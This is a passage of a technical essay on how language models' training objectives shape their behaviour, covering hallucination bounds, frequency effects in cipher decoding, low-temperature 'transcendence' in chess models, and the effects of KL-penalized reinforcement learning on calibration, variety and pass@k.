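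To estimate how many birthdays a real corpus will leave out, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then roughly 20% of any further statements would concern people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't give. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of such facts wrong. The model may have memorized the 200 facts that appear once, but they matter because their number indicates how many others it never saw.

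This result assumes that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from another's. It also has correction terms, the largest of which is $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training statements. This term is about 0.12 for a million statements, which removes more than half of the 20%, but only about 0.015 for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the predicted error rate, so the estimate is not far too low either.

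### Why likelihood training produces calibration

The bound says little about a badly calibrated model, because a large $\delta$ can cancel everything else. Likelihood training tends to make $\delta$ small. Let $A$ be the set of statements the model accepts, $p(A)$ their share of the data and $q(A)$ their share of the model's output. Now multiply the probability of everything in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The training loss changes by

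$$-\,p(A)\ln s + \ln\big(1 - q(A) + s\,q(A)\big)$$

At $s=1$ the slope of this expression is $q(A) - p(A)$, whose size is $\delta$. If accepted statements make up 80% of the data but only 70% of the model's output, making them all slightly more probable lowers the loss. Training that can make this adjustment will keep making it until the two shares agree. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration in the base model and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

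None of this depends on the order of the tokens. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't rely on next-word prediction, and they reject a popular explanation that does, in which a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to invent a date because it has no other way to finish the sentence. They reply that, statistically, next-word prediction matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. Sampling one token at a time may add further errors, but the same bound would apply to a model that produced whole sentences at once.

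A program can avoid hallucinating if it doesn't have to match the data. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

The bound applies to text sampled at the model's own probabilities, so the way an operator chooses outputs also matters. Suppose 30% of the people in the corpus who are asked for an unfamiliar birthday say "I don't know". For a person it has never seen, a calibrated model gives that response a probability of 30% and each date about 0.2%. Sampling then produces an invented date 70% of the time, while choosing the likeliest response always produces "I don't know". Choosing the likeliest response helps less in practice than in this example, because someone writing an obituary usually knows the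 date and has no reason to write "I don't know".

Misspecification can cause errors, as missing facts can. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. After "completely out of", it has no information about whether the sentence began with "she" or "he", so it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar difficulty when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered two or three in all ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

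Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations in finished chatbots partly to how developers test them. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". They suggest that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. With a nine-point penalty, for example, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 90% chance of being correct. This part of their argument is about scoring, so it would also apply to a model that was never trained on a corpus.

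### Likely answers are easier to produce

How often a subject appears in the corpus still affects how well recent models recall it. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested what models could recall about people and things without naming them in the questions. The models did better on popular subjects than on obscure ones, and for the largest models this was true in every category.

That is to be expected when a model has seen little about a subject. More surprisingly, frequency also matters when the model has all the information it needs and only has to follow a rule. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as decoding rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They started with sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They swapped in less likely words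 to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and shuffled the result to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The decoding rule is the same for all three sentences, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and only 13% of the least likely ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one. In the published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found similar effects in Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0.

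They explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

Only one message fits a given rot-13 text, so a perfect decoder could ignore $P(\text{output})$. A network that has learned the cipher imperfectly can't narrow the text to one message, so its choice also depends on how common each candidate is. Suppose the coded letters are 50 times as probable under the right word as under a similar wrong word. If both words are equally common, the model gives the right one a probability of 98%. If the wrong word is 200 times as common, the right word's probability falls to 20%. GPT-4's mistakes often fit this pattern. For example, it decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

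McCoy and colleagues use "autoregression" to mean the training task of next-word prediction. Their Bayesian argument depends only on the probability of the whole output, which is the same whatever order a program writes it in. If the argument is right, a masked diffusion model trained on the same text should have the same weakness, although all five models in their experiments write from left to right. The preprint's longer list of "embers" also includes the inability to change text the model has already produced, which comes from the sampling loop, and sensitivity to how the text is split into tokens, which comes from neither the loop nor the objective.

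They also found that models do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common online as rot-2, which moves each letter two places, and GPT-4 was much better at rot-13. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The likely cause is that the training data contains fewer examples of the rarer task.

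The evidence that the training objective causes these effects is indirect. The models had also gone through instruction tuning, which McCoy and colleagues left out of their analysis on the grounds that next-word prediction takes up far more of the training. They claim only that unlikely outputs are harder for such models to produce, not impossible.

### Does training for reasoning remove the effect?

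In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On the cipher, o1 got 92% of the most likely messages right and 47% of the least likely. Its worst result was almost as good as GPT-4's best, but it still did better on likely messages than on unlikely ones.

The difference between common and rare tasks shrank much more. When forming acronyms, o1 was right 100% of the time using the first letters of words and 99.9% using the second letters, which is a much rarer task. But it used far more tokens on the rare version. When McCoy and colleagues made a sorting task harder by starting every word with the letter i, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. They suggest the remaining sensitivity might come from how the model generates text, or from a preference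 for lines of reasoning that lead to likely answers. OpenAI has not published enough about o1 to determine which.

In a newer test, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026, *The Riddle Riddle*) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words of each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred people recruited at Princeton University did better on the altered versions, averaging 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals.

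Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to answer the altered version correctly. This fits McCoy's account well, since a text that begins like a famous riddle usually ends with the famous answer. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a literal reading in most cases, so not every model has this weakness.

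In *MemoReason* (2026), nine models answered questions about documents in which invented names and facts had replaced familiar ones. All nine did worse when the change altered the correct answer, but only three did significantly worse when the answer stayed the same. None of the nine used an extended reasoning mode, which probably matters. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models were generally more robust on counterintuitive probability problems with explicit reasoning than without it.

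### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that training a model to match human text does not limit it to human ability. His reason is that predicting a text is a different task from producing it.

His simplest example is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Whoever writes the page can choose 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8633, 89, 97". A model that reads 8633 must factor it to predict what follows. With primes hundreds of digits long, the writer still only has to multiply, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time. Lin and colleagues' collection of formulas with their solutions has the same structure.

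The order of the text matters in this example, because a model given the primes first would only have to multiply. But a different training order doesn't remove the difficulty altogether. Masked diffusion in effect averages over all orders of the three numbers, and the product comes first in a third of them.

Yudkowsky gives other examples that don't involve hidden arithmetic. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, and a news story records the events of a day. Writing down a result takes less knowledge than predicting it. People also spend hours on text that a model has to predict in one quick pass per token. Even human mistakes are hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict his errors and perform them on stage without being prone to them herself.

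Yudkowsky also says that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader called this a type error, because people also predict what they see and hear, and could always do it better. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only to refute the argument that imitating human text gives a model no reason to become more capable than the people who wrote it. That narrower claim is correct, because finding any remaining predictable structure in the text lowers the loss, even if the model is already at human level.

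Another commenter objected that rewarding better prediction doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size will achieve it. For example, no amount of likelihood training will make a model factor the numbers that protect bank transfers. A later reviewer added that the question had become less relevant because developers now also train models in other ways.

A model that predicts its data well can also perform poorly when it writes. A perfect predictor of weak chess players' moves would need detailed information about their blunders, but a program that sampled moves from its probabilities would blunder as often as the players do.

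### Better chess than the players in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this by training transformers with 50 million parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the written moves and the results, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Zhang and colleagues then rated the models by having them play the chess program Stockfish.

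The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 when sampled at a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the likeliest token. That is higher than the rating of any player in their training data. They did not surpass the best of those players at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

A short proof explains the result at temperature 1. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally, and player $i$ chooses moves from a distribution $f_i$ with average score $R(f_i)$. A perfectly trained model learns the average of those distributions, $\bar f$, so that

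$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average can't exceed the largest value in it. Lowering the temperature changes the outcome because it works like a majority vote. If three players face the same three positions and each makes a mistake in a different one, the majority is right in all three. But the majority is wrong in all three if two of the players make the same mistake in every position, with each player right only once.

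| | Good moves when mistakes differ | Good moves when mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Copying one player | 67% | 33% |
| Matching the mixture of players | 67% | 33% |
| Choosing the likeliest move | 100% | 0% |

Copying one player and matching the mixture give the same average score here, but the copy makes the same mistake every time a given position comes up, while a model that matches the mixture makes it only some of the time. If the moves so far reveal who is playing, a well-matched model will also lean toward that player's habits. Choosing the most likely move departs from the distribution the model was trained to match, and it produces a style of play that may belong to none of the three players.

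Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average across positions, but by more than 5 in some. This makes sense if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally make game-losing mistakes that differ from player to player.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think the stronger players' choices were too similar, and they found less variety in common positions as the rating limit rose. They think that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who does. A vote can remove errors that vary from person to person, but it can't supply an idea that hardly any of the voters had.

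### Temperature works on tokens

The vote in this proof is over complete moves, but the models wrote their moves one character at a time, and the program applied the temperature to each character. Suppose the model gives the pawn move e4 a probability of 0.40 and the knight moves Nf3 and Nc3 probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25. At a very low temperature, the program starts with N, because the knight moves total 0.60, and then plays Nf3 instead of e4, just as greedy decoding wrote "rain stops" instead of "sun returns".

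At a temperature of one half the results are:

| Move | Model's probability | Temperature applied to whole moves | Temperature applied to each character |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4 | 40% | 46% | 31% |
| Nf3 | 35% | 36% | 46% |
| Nc3 | 25% | 18% | 23% |

So the order in which a program writes affects how well a low temperature works, even if the model matches its data perfectly. The gap between the two methods can be larger for long answers, because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways and its probability is split among them. Sampling several complete solutions and voting on their final results, as in the GSM8K experiment that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, avoids much of this problem.

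### Sources that know different things

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied the same effect with facts. They invented a network of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about it, each with their own random mistakes. When 100 experts were right about only 20% of the facts, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

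Real people often share misconceptions, so their errors don't cancel out neatly. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On an equal mix of questions, each scores 70%. If the specialist writes 90% of the text in each field, a model that matches that text is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time, even at a temperature of 1.

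This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. They note that the result may change without that assumption. The factoring example is also compatible with the proof, because the web page's author always lists the right factors and so already has a perfect score by the proof's measure. The model would do better than the author only if the author had to factor a product that someone else supplied.

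Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. Abreu and colleagues describe how a model could go somewhat further by combining facts from different people. If one person names a woman's employer and another gives the employer's city, a model could infer which city she works in, although neither person knew. Abreu and colleagues argue that training favours this when learning the separate facts and a rule for combining them is simpler than memorizing every combination. The ability then comes from how the network generalizes, because a question that never appears in the data has no frequency to match.

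## What does reinforcement learning change?

Reinforcement learning leaves the token-by-token writing procedure alone. What changes is where the training sequences come from and how much weight each one gets.

Both kinds of training follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves the objective fastest. For maximum likelihood, it is an average over the data distribution $p$:

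$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log q_\theta(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x)\big]$$

In RL the objective is the average reward of the model's own outputs, $\sum_x q_\theta(x)\,r(x)$. Since $\nabla q_\theta = q_\theta \nabla \log q_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\big[r(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_\theta}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x)\big]$$

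The term $\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x)$ appears in the gradients of both objectives, and by the chain rule of probability it is a sum over tokens. A single RL update therefore looks a lot like next-token training, because it makes each token of a sequence more probable given the ones before it. In RL, however, the model generates the sequence, and the reward determines the size of the update.

Once a base model has learned the toy corpus perfectly, more likelihood training doesn't change it, because the updates from the three sentences cancel out. Suppose the model is then trained with RL, with a reward of 1 for "rain continues" and 0 for the other two sentences. At first, about 25 of every 100 outputs are "rain continues", and only those produce an update. These updates make the sentence more likely, so it appears more often in the next batch and keeps gaining probability.

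If all three sentences earned the same reward, the RL updates would also cancel on average. A model therefore learns nothing, on average, from its own unscored output. For the same reason, a developer can subtract the average reward from every score without changing the expected gradient. Outputs that score below average then get a negative weight, and training makes them less probable. Training on a corpus has no equivalent to these negative weights, because the corpus contains only examples to copy.

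### Reward with a penalty for drifting

With nothing to hold it back, this training would end with a model that writes "rain continues" every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability on a second-best text lowers the average. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $p_0$:

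$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[r(x)\big] - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

The number $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best $q$, write both terms as one sum, using natural logarithms:

$$J(q) = -b\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}} = b\ln Z - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}$$

Here $Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, so the best possible model is $p^*$, which brings the KL divergence to zero. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it is also the standard justification for variational inference, a way of approximating Bayesian calculations.

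With $b = 0.5$, the factor $e^{r/b}$ is $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for "rain continues" and 1 for the others:

| Sentence | Before RL | Multiplied by the factor | After dividing by $Z \approx 2.60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain stops | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.135 |
| rain continues | 0.25 | 1.85 | 0.711 |
| sun returns | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.154 |

The base model scores 0.25 on this objective, and the highest possible score is 0.48. A model that always wrote "rain continues" would score only 0.31, because the penalty would cancel most of its reward.

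The probability of "rain" as the first word rises from 0.60 to about 0.85, even though "rain" is rewarded only if "continues" follows. The average factor is 0.583 × 1 + 0.417 × 7.39 ≈ 3.66 after "rain" and 1 after "sun", so the new probabilities of the two openings are in the ratio 0.60 × 3.66 to 0.40 × 1. At the optimum, every next-token probability depends on the rewards that may follow. The model can still generate from those probabilities one token at a time. The same formula also applies to a diffusion model, because the formula doesn't depend on the order in which tokens are generated.

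Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r/b}$ is the strength of the evidence for each text, and $p^*$ is the posterior. Suppose somebody used the base model's probabilities to guess which of the three sentences a stranger had written, then found a clue 7.39 times as likely if the stranger had written "rain continues". Updating on that clue would give the probabilities in the last column of the table.

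But the "clue" in fine-tuning is a preference that the developer chose, not an observation. The new number, 0.85, is how often a model should write "rain" to get the best balance of reward and penalty. It does not estimate the share of sentences that begin with "rain", which is still 0.60 in the corpus. A different reward would give a different number from the same corpus.

As the penalty weakens, the probability of "rain continues" rises from 0.48 at $b = 1$ to 0.95 at $b = 0.25$ and 0.9999 at $b = 0.1$, approaching 1 as $b$ approaches zero. If "sun returns" also earned a reward of 1, the two would approach 38% and 62%, keeping the ratio they had in the base model. With no penalty, every split between them would have the same average reward, so the objective would not determine the split.

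*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) correctly concludes from the KL constraint that RL redistributes probability within the pretrained distribution, but this redistribution can be very large. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million and $b = 0.05$, its factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the optimum gives it a probability of 99.8%. The practical obstacle is sampling that answer even once, as it is with an untrained model.

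The formula also describes some kinds of training better than others. It fits RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network learns to predict which answers people prefer and supplies the reward. Developers training models to reason often replace that network with a program that checks the final answer, and some also drop the KL penalty. Without the penalty, other parts of the algorithm limit the size of each update, and the final model depends partly on when training stops.

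### Whose samples, and what score?

A model can learn from its own samples and still be trained to match a distribution. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the text and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. The student's reward for a text is $\ln p_T(x) - \ln q_\theta(x)$, where $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution and $q_\theta$ is the student's. The average reward over the student's outputs is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\theta\,\|\,p_T)$, which is highest when the two distributions are identical.

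Suppose the perfect toy model is the teacher and the untrained model, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, is the student. "Rain stops" then gets a reward of ln(0.35/0.25) ≈ 0.34, "rain continues" gets 0, and "sun returns" gets ln(0.40/0.50) ≈ −0.22. Training makes the first sentence more common and the last less common until the student's probabilities match the corpus frequencies. The student learns only from its own samples, yet ends up with the distribution that maximum likelihood would have given it.

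Filtered imitation also starts from the model's own samples but uses a different test. The model generates many answers, a checker discards the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. If "rain continues" and "sun returns" both pass, 38% of the remaining answers are "rain continues" and 62% are "sun returns". The KL-penalized optimum approaches the same split as the penalty goes to zero.

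| Method | Who writes the training sequences | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | The authors of the corpus | Resemblance to the corpus |
| Ordinary distillation | A teacher model | Resemblance to the teacher |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | Resemblance to the teacher |
| Filtered imitation | The model itself | Answers that pass a check |
| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | High scores, with low ones pushed down |

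*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of filtered imitation. The task is to multiply a string of numbers, each 1 or −1. Some training examples give only the answer, while others write out the running product first, so that for −1, 1, −1 the output is −1, −1, 1. The long format is easy to learn because each step needs only one multiplication. With 50 numbers, learning to produce the answer in one step would take an impractical number of examples.

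Suppose a quarter of the examples are long. Next-token training produces a model that writes the long format a quarter of the time and gets those answers right. The rest of the time it guesses, so when sampled at temperature 1 it is right 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5% of the time. Under greedy decoding it always gives a short answer, so it does no better than chance even after about 13 million examples.

Now discard the wrong answers. All the long ones survive but only half the short ones do, so a long share of $p$ becomes

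$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

One round raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, and further rounds raise it to 57% and 73%. Greedy decoding switches to the long format once the share passes one third, and accuracy jumps to 100%. In a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the odds of a long answer double each round, so worked examples soon dominate even if they start out rare. In their experiments, RL algorithms that also use negative weights produced the same quick improvement.

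Long answers became more common because they were right more often, and no part of the reward was based on length. The improvement also depended on what the model had learned before RL. On seven-digit multiplication with only 10% worked examples, the model never learned the long format in the first stage, and RL could not make up for this.

The pattern held in part for a real language model. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked reasoning. RL quickly brought it to the accuracy of a model fine-tuned with worked reasoning for every problem. It then kept improving, and its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. They think these answers reflect material from pretraining.

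### Worse at predicting other people's text

If a tuned model's probabilities no longer estimate frequencies, it should predict ordinary text less well and its own output better. The toy model does both after RL. It needs an average of 2.21 bits to encode a sentence from the corpus, up from 1.56, but only 1.16 bits to encode one of its own.

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in an earlier generation of models. They compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with RLHF versions on web pages, scientific papers, news and chat transcripts. The RLHF versions were worse at predicting the next token on all of them, including the transcripts, which resemble the data used to tune such models. They stayed worse even after further next-token training on the text in question.

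On their own output, by contrast, the RLHF models assigned their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. In the RLHF models' answers to a given prompt, the most common stretch of about ten words appeared in 60 of the 100 on average. Some passages, which they call anchor spans, recurred word for word and in the same order across answers, with more varied text in between. The base models' answers did not show this pattern, even with sampling settings chosen to make the overall variety of wording similar.

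They suggest that the anchor spans work as an outline, and that any model that writes long coherent answers may have to give up some accuracy in predicting other text. The repetition is clear, but the outline explanation is less certain. A simple probe predicted upcoming tokens more accurately from the RLHF models' internal states than from the base models', but repetitive text is easier to predict with or without an outline.

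These models are old now, and newer measurements agree on the basic effect. *BehaviorBox* (2025) measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. It was more than 4 higher for Llama-7B-Chat than for its base model. The chat models did get better at some things, such as conversational phrases. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models find their own replies far more predictable than human ones, while base models find the two about equally predictable. (Whether a tuned model can still write as many different people is a separate question.)

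None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RL, because chat models usually go through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations first, and that also makes them match the corpus less closely.

### Confidence and variety

Likelihood training tends to make a model calibrated, as Kalai and colleagues showed in their analysis of hallucinations, but rewarding correct answers does not. Suppose the evidence leaves a 70% chance that the answer is A and a 30% chance that it is B. A model that answers in those proportions is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. One that always answers A is right 70% of the time, so the reward is highest for a model that gives A a probability of 100%.

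Experiments show the predicted drift. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, and tested it on competition mathematics. The model's confidence rose throughout training, including on wrong answers, and a measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left models overconfident. It offers another reason for the overconfidence. When the models reasoned their way to a decision, their samples varied little in confidence, so RL had no well-calibrated confidence levels to reinforce.

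*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the loss of calibration to the chat format rather than to RL, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) prevented the loss in two Qwen models by changing the RL objective to take confidence into account, and it matched or beat GRPO's accuracy. The loss during RL therefore comes from what developers reward and is not an inevitable result of training on the model's own samples.

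Reinforcement learning also reduces variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared the base model Qwen3-4B with a version they trained with GRPO. In 16 attempts at a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average and the RL model 3.2. The RL model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem". The drop in distinct final answers was smaller, from 9.4 per problem to 8.0.

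### A small share of the tokens

Such large differences in behaviour come from changes at surprisingly few positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compared the next-token probabilities of RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with the base model's at every position in text the trained versions had written. One training method left more than 98% of positions almost unchanged. Even DAPO, a less restrictive method with no KL penalty, left more than 83% almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

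Where the two models differed, the RL model's top-ranked token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time.

To test whether these few positions mattered, the team let the base model write and used the RL model's token only where the two models' probabilities clearly differed. On the 2024 AIME problems, changing about 38 tokens per answer, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to the RL model's level of 25%. With the stronger DAPO model, changing about 280 tokens raised accuracy from 8% to 44%. Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the first RL model's answers lowered its accuracy to 8%.

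Zhang and colleagues tried to find out what the changed tokens do. On 120 AIME problems, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the RL model 19.3%. When the base model wrote and the RL model took over wherever their favourite tokens differed, again about 4% of positions, accuracy was 18.4%. They then tried simpler changes:

| Change to the base model's writing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
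| None | 10.0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own favourite token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Use the RL model's favourite token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Insert "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.5% |

One opening word recovers about a third of the gain, presumably because more careful text tends to follow it. The rest depends on particular choices later in the answer. Copying the RL model's visible habits is not enough, since inserting "Wait" makes answers worse even though the RL model uses the word nearly six times per answer. In the successful answers examined, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

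After RL, a model can agree with its base at 96% of positions and still have a very different distribution over complete texts. Each borrowed token becomes part of the input for everything after it, and the mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model alone. Small changes in token probability also multiply across positions. If RL doubled the probability of the chosen token at 250 positions, the whole answer would become $2^{250}$, or about $10^{75}$, times as probable.

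### Are the abilities new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that RL mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With a single attempt, the average score rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its average is 96%, compared with 50% for the RL model.

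Yue and colleagues found this crossover across several model families and many tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. RL models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school problems it solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that its own base model could not.

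*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found similar changes during training. The model's answers became more like the base model's most likely output, and the model became less likely to produce the base model's original solutions, whether they were right or wrong. It got better at problems that the base model usually solved and worse at problems that the base model rarely solved.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, as in the earlier work, but applying it directly to a base model raised both. However, 32 attempts may be too few to settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues also applied RL directly to a base model, and their RL version was still well ahead at 64 attempts (51.9% against 43.3%) but about level at 256 (61.4% against 61.6%).

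Their mixed system, in which the base model writes and the RL model supplies 4% of the tokens, solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts. This was clearly more than the RL model solved, though the lead over the base model could be chance. So the RL model's choices can help on problems it fails to solve alone, and accuracy can improve without a loss of variety. But the mixture has to run both models at every step, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it finds solutions the base model could never write.

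The claim that a model could never write a particular solution is hard to test, since even random typing would produce a correct proof given enough attempts. These experiments used realistic numbers of attempts, on models with at most 32 billion parameters. They don't rule out that longer training on harder tasks would build abilities in stages, with each round making the next one's solutions common enough to find and reward. Yue and colleagues themselves recommend scaling up RL and letting models interact with an environment over many turns.

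### Is it really reinforcement learning?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO amounts to filtered imitation. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one a weight equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and only right answers earn a reward of 1, with 0 for the rest, the right ones get a weight of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. An answer's tokens share its weight equally. Apart from the KL penalty and the limit on update size, GRPO is therefore next-token training on the model's own answers, with positive weights for right ones and negative weights for wrong ones. In their experiments, a simplified method of this kind did about as well as GRPO.

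The algebra is sound and follows from the gradient at the start of this section. But the "in name only" objection is mostly about terminology. Many textbooks define RL as learning from one's own scored attempts, and ordinary imitation has no negative weights. This form of RL does little, though, to identify which step of an answer deserved the credit.

Samineni and colleagues also attribute the growing length of reasoning to how GRPO spreads the reward. Because the formula divides an answer's weight by its length, a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the growth to long answers being right more often. Both effects could occur in the same training run, but only the second is a sign of better reasoning.

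*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the parameters. It finds that RL and supervised fine-tuning change the structure of a network's weights in much the same way, and infers that the two are effectively equivalent. That inference is too strong, because *Sparse but Critical* finds that the two methods differ greatly in how many token predictions they change.

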